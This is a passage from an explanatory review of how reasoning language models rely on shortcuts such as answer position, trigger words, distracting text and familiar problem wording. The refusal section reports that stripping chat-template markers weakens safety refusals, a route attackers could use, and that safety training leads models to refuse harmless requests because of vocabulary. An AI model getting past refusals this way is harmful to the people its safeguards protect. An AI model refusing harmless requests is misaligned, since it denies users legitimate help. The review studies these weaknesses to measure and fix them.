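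Even the 27-point gain evidently came partly from the models getting better at the task in general, not only from reduced bias. False popularity claims had lowered average accuracy on that dataset from 64% to 47%, and the worked examples raised it to 74%, 10 points higher than it was without the claims.

### Shuffled law school questions

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found that shuffling the five answer options had almost no effect on accuracy. Ku tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test. After the shuffle, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.7% and DeepSeek-R1's from 97.7% to 97.4%. The questions were old enough that the models could have seen them in training, but a model that had memorised answer letters would have lost accuracy after the shuffle.

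Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were much less stable. The 7-billion-parameter model got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 only after shuffling. Ku takes the similarity of these counts as a sign of random error rather than a position preference. But random shuffling produces similar counts in either case, as the worked example shows.

Two other results support the conclusion better. No model chose some letters significantly more often than others, and with this many questions the test would usually detect a letter chosen 25% of the time instead of 20%. The small models were also inconsistent when the options weren't shuffled. Ku sampled five answers to each question, and the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of questions.

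The stronger models had few chances to show a preference, because a model that can answer 98% of the questions correctly rarely has to choose on any other basis.

### When reasoning reduces the bias and when it doesn't

A larger study gives models more chance to be wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D. They measured the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy over the four positions. These are some of the differences, in percentage points, with and without an instruction to reason step by step:

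| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most models, often greatly, though GPT-5.2 got worse when the prompt included examples. The benefit also varied by language. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B's difference was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, while GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

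All these results came from models with thinking mode off. Li and colleagues describe models that write long traces as nearly immune to position bias, but they tested this on only two models, both from DeepSeek. Thinking reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V4 had little bias even without thinking, and thinking slightly lowered its accuracy.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, got the opposite result on a task with no right answer. Their models chose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. Buchanan and Foster estimated, in log-odds, how much a model's preference shifted towards a portfolio just because it was option A. A shift of 2.628 means that a model would choose A 93% of the time between two equally attractive portfolios.

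The second pair of columns below shows the shift divided by the weight the model gives to one percentage point of expected return. The result is roughly how many percentage points of extra return the A position was worth.

| Model | Chance of choosing A, direct answer | Chance of choosing A, with reasoning | Value of position A, direct answer | Value of position A, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
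| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 24% | 1.0 point | −1.9 points |

Position also gained value relative to return in the first three models, so the increase in log-odds can't be explained entirely by written reasoning making them more decisive about everything. Greater decisiveness alone would inflate the log-odds without making position more important. Qwen3-8B's reversal is weaker evidence, because its preference had also reversed without any reasoning when Buchanan and Foster drew a different sample of portfolios.

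The type of task explains much of the conflict between the two studies. An MMLU question has a right answer, and working through it can give a model a reason to choose one option over the others. When two portfolios are equally attractive, the model has to choose one without such a reason, and may build its case around whichever it considered first.

Another of Buchanan and Foster's tests supports this. They swapped the two portfolios and counted how often seven models, answering without written reasoning, chose the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of cases where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the two were about equally attractive to the model. The same pattern could explain why DeepSeek-R1 was more sensitive to order on preference pairs than on chemistry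 questions it could solve.

Differences between models probably matter too, because Buchanan and Foster tested reasoning only in small models that weren't running in a thinking mode. But these differences can't explain everything, because both studies included Qwen3-8B, and reasoning made its bias slightly smaller on MMLU but not on portfolios.

Position can affect strong models even when a question has a right answer. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to tell an original machine learning study design from a version with a planted flaw, and they often chose the original in one order but not the other. The researchers then checked the models' explanations in these cases. Among the more capable models, over 86% of the explanations identified the planted flaw. The figure was 92% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although its position bias was among the most visible.

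These models could evidently find the flaw by reasoning, but order affected whether they did. This effect differs from a shortcut that replaces reasoning. Even when their answers stayed right, several models wrote longer traces and reported less confidence when the original design came second.

### Refusing because of a word or a format

Wording can also trigger a refusal. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can learn to base its refusals on a request's vocabulary instead of what the person wants. It might then refuse to explain how users can check their own websites for vulnerabilities. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, studied this cue and a less obvious one, the chat template, which is the set of markers that software puts around a request to show where the user's message begins and ends.

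To find the trigger words, they took harmful requests that a model refused and replaced one token at a time with a neutral mask. They kept the model's reasoning trace fixed and measured how much the probability of the refusal changed. For token *i*, the score is

$$\mathrm{TSS}(x_i) = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\Big(\log P(y_t \mid \text{masked prompt}) - \log P(y_t \mid \text{full prompt})\Big)\right|$$

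where *A* is the set of token positions in the refusal and each probability also depends on the trace and the earlier refusal tokens. If masking "exploit" lowers the average log-probability from −0.2 to −1.4, the word scores 1.2. Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over three versions of the prompt, with no template, part of it and all of it.

A word can have a high score without being a shortcut. In a request for help building a bomb, "bomb" should affect the decision because it shows the harmful intent. The better test is to give the model a harmless request that contains the same word, which it should answer.

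Liu and colleagues removed the template's markers and left the request unchanged. Safety-trained models then resisted harmful requests less often on every benchmark they tried. This is a serious weakness, since an attacker may be able to remove the markers too. However, the format without the template is unfamiliar to the model, which may behave less like an assistant overall. Comparing the loss of refusals with the loss of other trained behaviours would help to show whether removing the template weakens refusal in particular or trained behaviour in general.

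They also followed the two cues through a reinforcement learning run:

- **Updates 0 to 40:** Reward rose quickly, refusals of harmless requests increased, and removing the template made a growing difference.
- **Updates 40 to 100:** The template mattered less, but the model refused still more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues infer that it had begun to rely on trigger words.
- **After update 100:** Reward levelled off near its maximum and the training signal became very weak.

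The last phase matches what GRPO's formula predicts once every response earns full reward. From then on, training can't correct a bad reason for refusing. The move from template to words is less certain, because a model that was becoming more cautious in general would show a similar rise in needless refusals.

Their remedy had two parts. First, the training rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests that GPT-4o had written using the same high-scoring words, such as questions about defending a system. Second, an added term in the training objective encouraged the model to give the same safe response when it couldn't attend to the template. In reinforcement learning, this term applied only to responses that a judge had rated as safe.

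In 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the method reduced the damage from removing the template by up to 72% and cut needless refusals by over 58%. It also preserved general reasoning better than standard safety training. But its first part, like McCoy and colleagues' HANS-like training examples, may remove a particular cue without teaching the general skill, which here is judging intent.

### Tracing a cue to reinforcement learning

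An order test can show that a model relies on a cue. To find out where that reliance came from, researchers need the same model before and after reinforcement learning, plus a control run like those in *Of Chains and Gains*. Most studies of position effects lack these comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in more than one stage of training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and the distilled Llama learned by imitation. Li and colleagues switched a thinking mode on and off, which tests the effect of writing a reasoning trace but doesn't test the effect of the training that taught the model to write it.

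The refusal study comes closer because it follows one model through training, but Liu and colleagues report that supervised safety training commonly produces the same problems. This suggests that the problems come more from training data in which sensitive words nearly always appear with refusals than from reinforcement learning.

Unbalanced data could produce a position preference in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) tested ten language models on writing multiple-choice questions and found that nearly all put the right answer at D too rarely. Gemini 3 Pro favoured B and C, while Llama models often favoured A. If a developer used Gemini's questions for RLVR, a model that picked B or C when unsure would earn more reward than one that guessed evenly, even if the verifier made no mistakes. Shuffling the options before training would remove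 this incentive.

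## Tests that add irrelevant text or alter the problem

Shuffling the options doesn't change what a question asks. Adding a sentence or changing a condition might, so a lower score on an altered problem is harder to interpret. Suppose Ana buys 5 pens at $2 each, and a model correctly works out that she pays $10. After someone alters the problem, the model could lose the mark because of:

- a learned shortcut: the new question is how many pens Ana buys, and the model answers 10 because it multiplies the two numbers, as problems like this usually require
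- a reasonable distraction: the new text mentions that the shop charges $3 for delivery, and the model answers $13, as many people would
- a faulty problem: the rewriter turns "5 pens at $2 each" into "5 pens for $2" but leaves $10 in the answer key, so the grader marks the correct answer of $2 wrong

A test score alone can't separate these causes, but some controls can. If several people solve the altered problem independently and agree with the answer key, the problem probably isn't faulty. If most of them also ignore the added text, the model's use of it is harder to justify. When a model uses a shortcut, its wrong answer often matches the right answer to the original problem. Adding unrelated text of the same length shows how much the extra length alone lowers the score. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* alters the text with fixed rules, because a language model that rewrites a problem can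 make it ambiguous.

### An unrelated sentence after a mathematics problem

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would cause errors on any mathematics problem. They started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek-V3 could solve. GPT-4o added text to each one, up to 20 times, until DeepSeek-V3 got it wrong. This worked on 574 problems, and DeepSeek-R1 also got 114 of the altered versions wrong.

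When people checked the altered problems that had seemed to make DeepSeek-R1 fail, only 60% still had their original meaning. The model's answer was wrong on about 80% of those, so only about 48% of the apparent failures were real mistakes (0.6 × 0.8). A search that keeps whatever produces a "wrong" answer will collect faulty problems, so other methods of altering problems may produce a smaller share of them.

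The researchers then chose three general sentences and added each to 225 problems. This is how the error rate compared with the rate without any addition:

| Added text | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of your earnings | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| A fact about how much cats sleep | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
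| At least one of the three caused an error | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

According to the paper's abstract, the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. In the table, it made no difference to DeepSeek-R1 and only a small difference to the distilled model.

The tripling in the last row also overstates the effect of the additions, because it gives a model three chances to fail. DeepSeek-R1's error rate was 1.5% without any addition. If it made errors independently at that rate, it would fail at least once in three tries 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³), close to the measured 4.5%. But a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so the rate for three tries without additions would be lower than 4.4%, and the additions may have caused some of the increase. Even the suggestion about 175, which doubled the error rate, added only 1.5 percentage points.

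The more harmful sentences were also ones that a model could plausibly use in solving the problem. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the opening cost in 10 months, so her monthly revenue is $4,000. With the savings advice added, a model answered $4,625. That is the revenue she would need if she set aside 20% of her profit before recovering the opening cost (2,500 / 0.8 + 1,500). The model had apparently mistaken the advice for a condition of the problem.

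The additions also made responses longer. With an added sentence, 28% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 26% of OpenAI o1's were more than 1.5 times as long as without it. Some of this would happen anyway, since two responses to the same prompt often differ in length.

### Longer reasoning about a trivial question

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested whether thinking longer helps a model ignore irrelevant text. One of their prompts begins "You have a board game and a video game". It then adds remarks such as "There is 13% probability that they are imported from abroad" and a friend's view that you are unlikely to own more than 38 games. It ends with the instruction "Calculate how many games you have in total right now".

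Claude Opus 4 gave the expected answer, 2, when it answered without a reasoning trace. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered 2 more than once but decided that the percentages must matter. It answered 26, because 13 × 2 is even and less than 38.

The researchers compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In one experiment, they told the model to use all of a set token budget. As the budget grew, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on these questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect, and two Qwen models improved. In the other experiment, the researchers didn't set the length, and they sorted five responses to each question from shortest to longest. With five distracting remarks in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest.

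Sorting responses by length can't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is failing to solve a problem. Results on logic puzzles suggest this matters. In these, a model uses clues to work out, for example, which of eight people plays tennis. When the researchers sorted responses by length, longer ones were less accurate for all nine models. But when they set the reasoning budget, four of the models became more accurate with more reasoning, and most of the others showed no clear trend.

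The budget experiment has a different weakness, since an order to use every token may suggest that the question has a hidden difficulty. However, Claude models also got worse on the counting questions when told they didn't need to use the whole budget, so longer reasoning does seem to harm their performance on these questions.

The type of added text mattered a great deal. The models had trouble with text that looked like part of a mathematics problem. When Gema and colleagues instead added remarks about philosophy, psychology or AI alignment, accuracy fell by at most about 2 percentage points, even though one remark claimed that 90% of models agreed on a total of 4.

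This could be a shortcut, if the models learned from ordinary word problems that every number has a use. The models could also have been reasonably distracted, because the prompt about games asks for a calculation and mentions a friend's doubts about the total, both of which are strange if the answer is simply two. The study has no human scores on these questions to help decide between the explanations.

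### A familiar framing

A variant of the counting task provides clearer evidence of a shortcut. The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday. One prompt describes a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, then ends with "Calculate how many rooms there are". The answer is 1. Models often wrote that the problem resembled the birthday paradox and then tried to apply the paradox's solution.

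On these questions, o3 became more accurate when Gema and colleagues added more irrelevant puzzle sentences. If extra text were the problem, accuracy should have fallen. They think the additions made the famous paradox harder to recognise, so o3 answered the question it had been asked. They couldn't read o3's traces to confirm this, but it is hard to think of another reason why more distractions would help.

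Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did little harm on older tests. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine tasks on which larger models had once done worse than smaller ones, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved with more reasoning. Accuracy also barely changed on GSM-IC, a set of school word problems with irrelevant sentences added, even though the researchers kept only the most confusing additions. The distractions in those problems are simple, and the models usually wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on them.

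### When a plausible cue is wrong

Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from 0 to 10, using facts such as their daily hours of study, sleep and exercise. Study time was the best predictor, and its correlation with actual grades was 0.73. When several models reasoned for longer, they gave study time less weight and relied more on sleep and stress.

One student studied for 6.2 hours a day and got a grade of 7.3. Claude Opus 4 predicted a grade of 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a short reasoning trace and 5 with a long one. In the long trace, it reasoned that 9 hours of daily exercise and only 6.4 hours of sleep would hurt the student's performance.

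That is a sensible inference from the prompt, so it isn't clearly a shortcut. The data may also be misleading. In this record and three others printed in the paper, study, sleep, exercise, social life and extracurricular activities add up to exactly 24 hours, which leaves no time for meals or travel, so "exercise" may include whatever time the other categories didn't cover.

Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades made the predictions more accurate and led the models to emphasize study time again. It also stopped longer reasoning from making most models worse, though o3-mini was still an exception. The traces suggest that the models found the most similar students among the examples and predicted similar grades.

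This works only if the examples are representative. In another version, the researchers changed the data so that more study went with lower grades within each group of students, but with higher grades overall. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 points when the examples came from the same group as the student, and 1.2 to 1.5 points when they came from a different group. Longer reasoning didn't reduce the larger error.

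### Distracting documents and old conversations

The added text in these experiments is short, but a model that searches the web or continues a long conversation may have to deal with thousands of irrelevant words. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested this on 2,766 questions from 11 benchmarks. (This is a third team led by a Lee.) They put random documents, an unrelated chat or a related but useless text before each question. These are some of the average scores:

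| Model | Nothing added | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Related text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline result, a loss of up to 80%, comes from the last row. The researchers averaged the scores using the harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a large influence. For the distilled Llama, related text lowered one tool-use score from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for much of the fall. With an ordinary average, the model's score still shows a large loss, from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%.

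Random documents control for the effect of extra text. They lowered Gemini's average by 7 points, while related text lowered it by about 30, so most of the second drop came from the text's content. The effect varied greatly between tasks, and on AIME 2025 it also varied between models. Related text lowered Gemini's score from 87.7 to 83.2 and GPT-OSS's from 93.0 to 90.0, but DeepSeek-R1's from 76.0 to 41.4.

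Some of the altered questions may have been faulty. For most tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the related text, and a language model then checked that it neither changed nor revealed the answer. This check removed only 2.7% of the questions. The risk of faulty questions seems greatest on BBQ, a test of social bias in which the right answer is often that the prompt doesn't provide enough information. A long text on the same subject could appear to provide the missing information. DeepSeek-R1's score on BBQ fell from 93.0 to 33.7 with related text, but only to 87.0 with random documents.

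Lee and colleagues also sorted responses by length. Without added text, longer responses were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. With related text, longer responses were less accurate on every benchmark tested. Models also wrote more when the added text was more similar to the question, which suggests that they were assessing whether the text was relevant. As before, confusion could explain both the length and the errors.

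### Training models to ignore distractions

Lee and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO on questions that included distracting text. In one version, only the final answer earned reward. In the other, a response could also earn reward by quoting or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt, which a judge model compared with a reference. These are the average scores on questions with related but useless text:

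| Model | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and source reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Rewarding the source helped, but the answer reward produced most of the gain in the two smaller models. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that answer-only reinforcement learning fails to make models robust. It is also evidence against the idea that such training generally makes models easier to distract, at least when the training questions contain distractions.

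The largest gain reported for the source reward seems to be a mistake. With random documents, Qwen3-4B's average reportedly rose from 35.7 to 55.5, but the 11 individual scores have a harmonic mean of about 44.6. That is still higher than the 38.1 from the answer reward.

Models that write long traces seem to resist distraction better than ordinary ones. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant information to mathematics problems in Bangla. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, while ordinary models prompted to reason step by step lost up to 41, though the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. The most harmful additions gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the problem, like the delivery fee in the example about pens.

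### Changing a problem so that the usual method fails

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed the problems instead of adding text. For *MATH-Perturb*, they took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and made two versions of each. In the simple version, the original method still works but gives a different answer. In the hard version, a small change in the wording makes the original method fail.

One original problem seats ten people at a round table, chooses three at random and asks for the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a particular order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then be in the middle, which happens in a third of the orders, so the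 answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |

These problems are unlikely to be faulty, because a second annotator checked every answer. The researchers also reviewed every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key and confirmed that the key was right.

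The drop in the last column doesn't measure the effect of shortcuts alone, because the hard versions also require more advanced mathematics. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the hard versions. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning that the model kept an old assumption or applied the old method without checking whether it still worked. The samples are small, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that shortcuts caused a substantial minority of the errors.

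A model that falls back on the old solution may not do so every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version of the round-table problem in half of 20 attempts. Of the failures, 30% came from treating the hard version as the original problem.

*RIDE* (2025) is similarly hard to interpret because it rewrites competition problems to make them more difficult. Accuracy fell by an average of about 22%, and even GPT-5 did worse, but a model that used no shortcuts would also be expected to do worse on more difficult problems.

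If a model does worse on an easier version of a problem, added difficulty can't be the reason. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) changed well-known logic puzzles until the answers were trivial. The best of the 11 models it tested were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the easy versions, often because they recalled the original solution. Prompts that encouraged careful thinking helped but didn't close the gap. However, a model might assume that the user had misquoted a famous puzzle and answer the version it thought the user meant.

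Comparing models with people can help test that explanation, since people also recognise famous puzzles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared the two on altered riddles that look like ordinary ones but require a different approach. It found systematic differences between models and people, with the riddle format prompting models to use the wrong strategy. This makes it less likely that the altered questions were unclear, although the study didn't identify which features of the format were responsible.

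### Which weaknesses have shrunk

Changing only the numbers in a problem now lowers models' accuracy much less than it once did. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which changed numbers reduced models' accuracy on MATH by 58% to 80%. In their own tests, the three reasoning models did about as well on the simple versions as on the originals. Some older models showed clear signs of memorisation. MetaMath-13B's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems adapted from MATH's training set, but not on those adapted from its test set.

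Other tests show similar signs of progress. Ramanujan Machine, a research project that tests models on altered problems in symbolic mathematics, reports that leading models are resilient to the changes and may be moving beyond memorisation. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that reasoning models cope better than others with altered questions about what people believe. It attributes most of their improvement on such tasks to models becoming more powerful in general, and part of it to reasoning making them more robust.

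Unfamiliar wording can still reduce accuracy sharply. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026) tested twelve models on standard computer science problems. Some were in the class P, for which efficient algorithms exist, and others were NP-complete, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Language-model agents repeatedly reworded the problems to make them harder for models. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on the P problems and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete ones.

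The losses were greatest on some of the most familiar P problems. In one family, finding groups of connected or unconnected points in a network, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 46.7% when the textbook phrasing was removed. The study suggests that part of the models' original advantage on P problems came from recognising standard wording. But the agents searched for versions that models would fail, so ordinary rewording would probably cause smaller losses. People can also take longer to recognise a familiar problem when the description is unusual, so testing people on the same reworded problems would show how much of the loss is specific to models.
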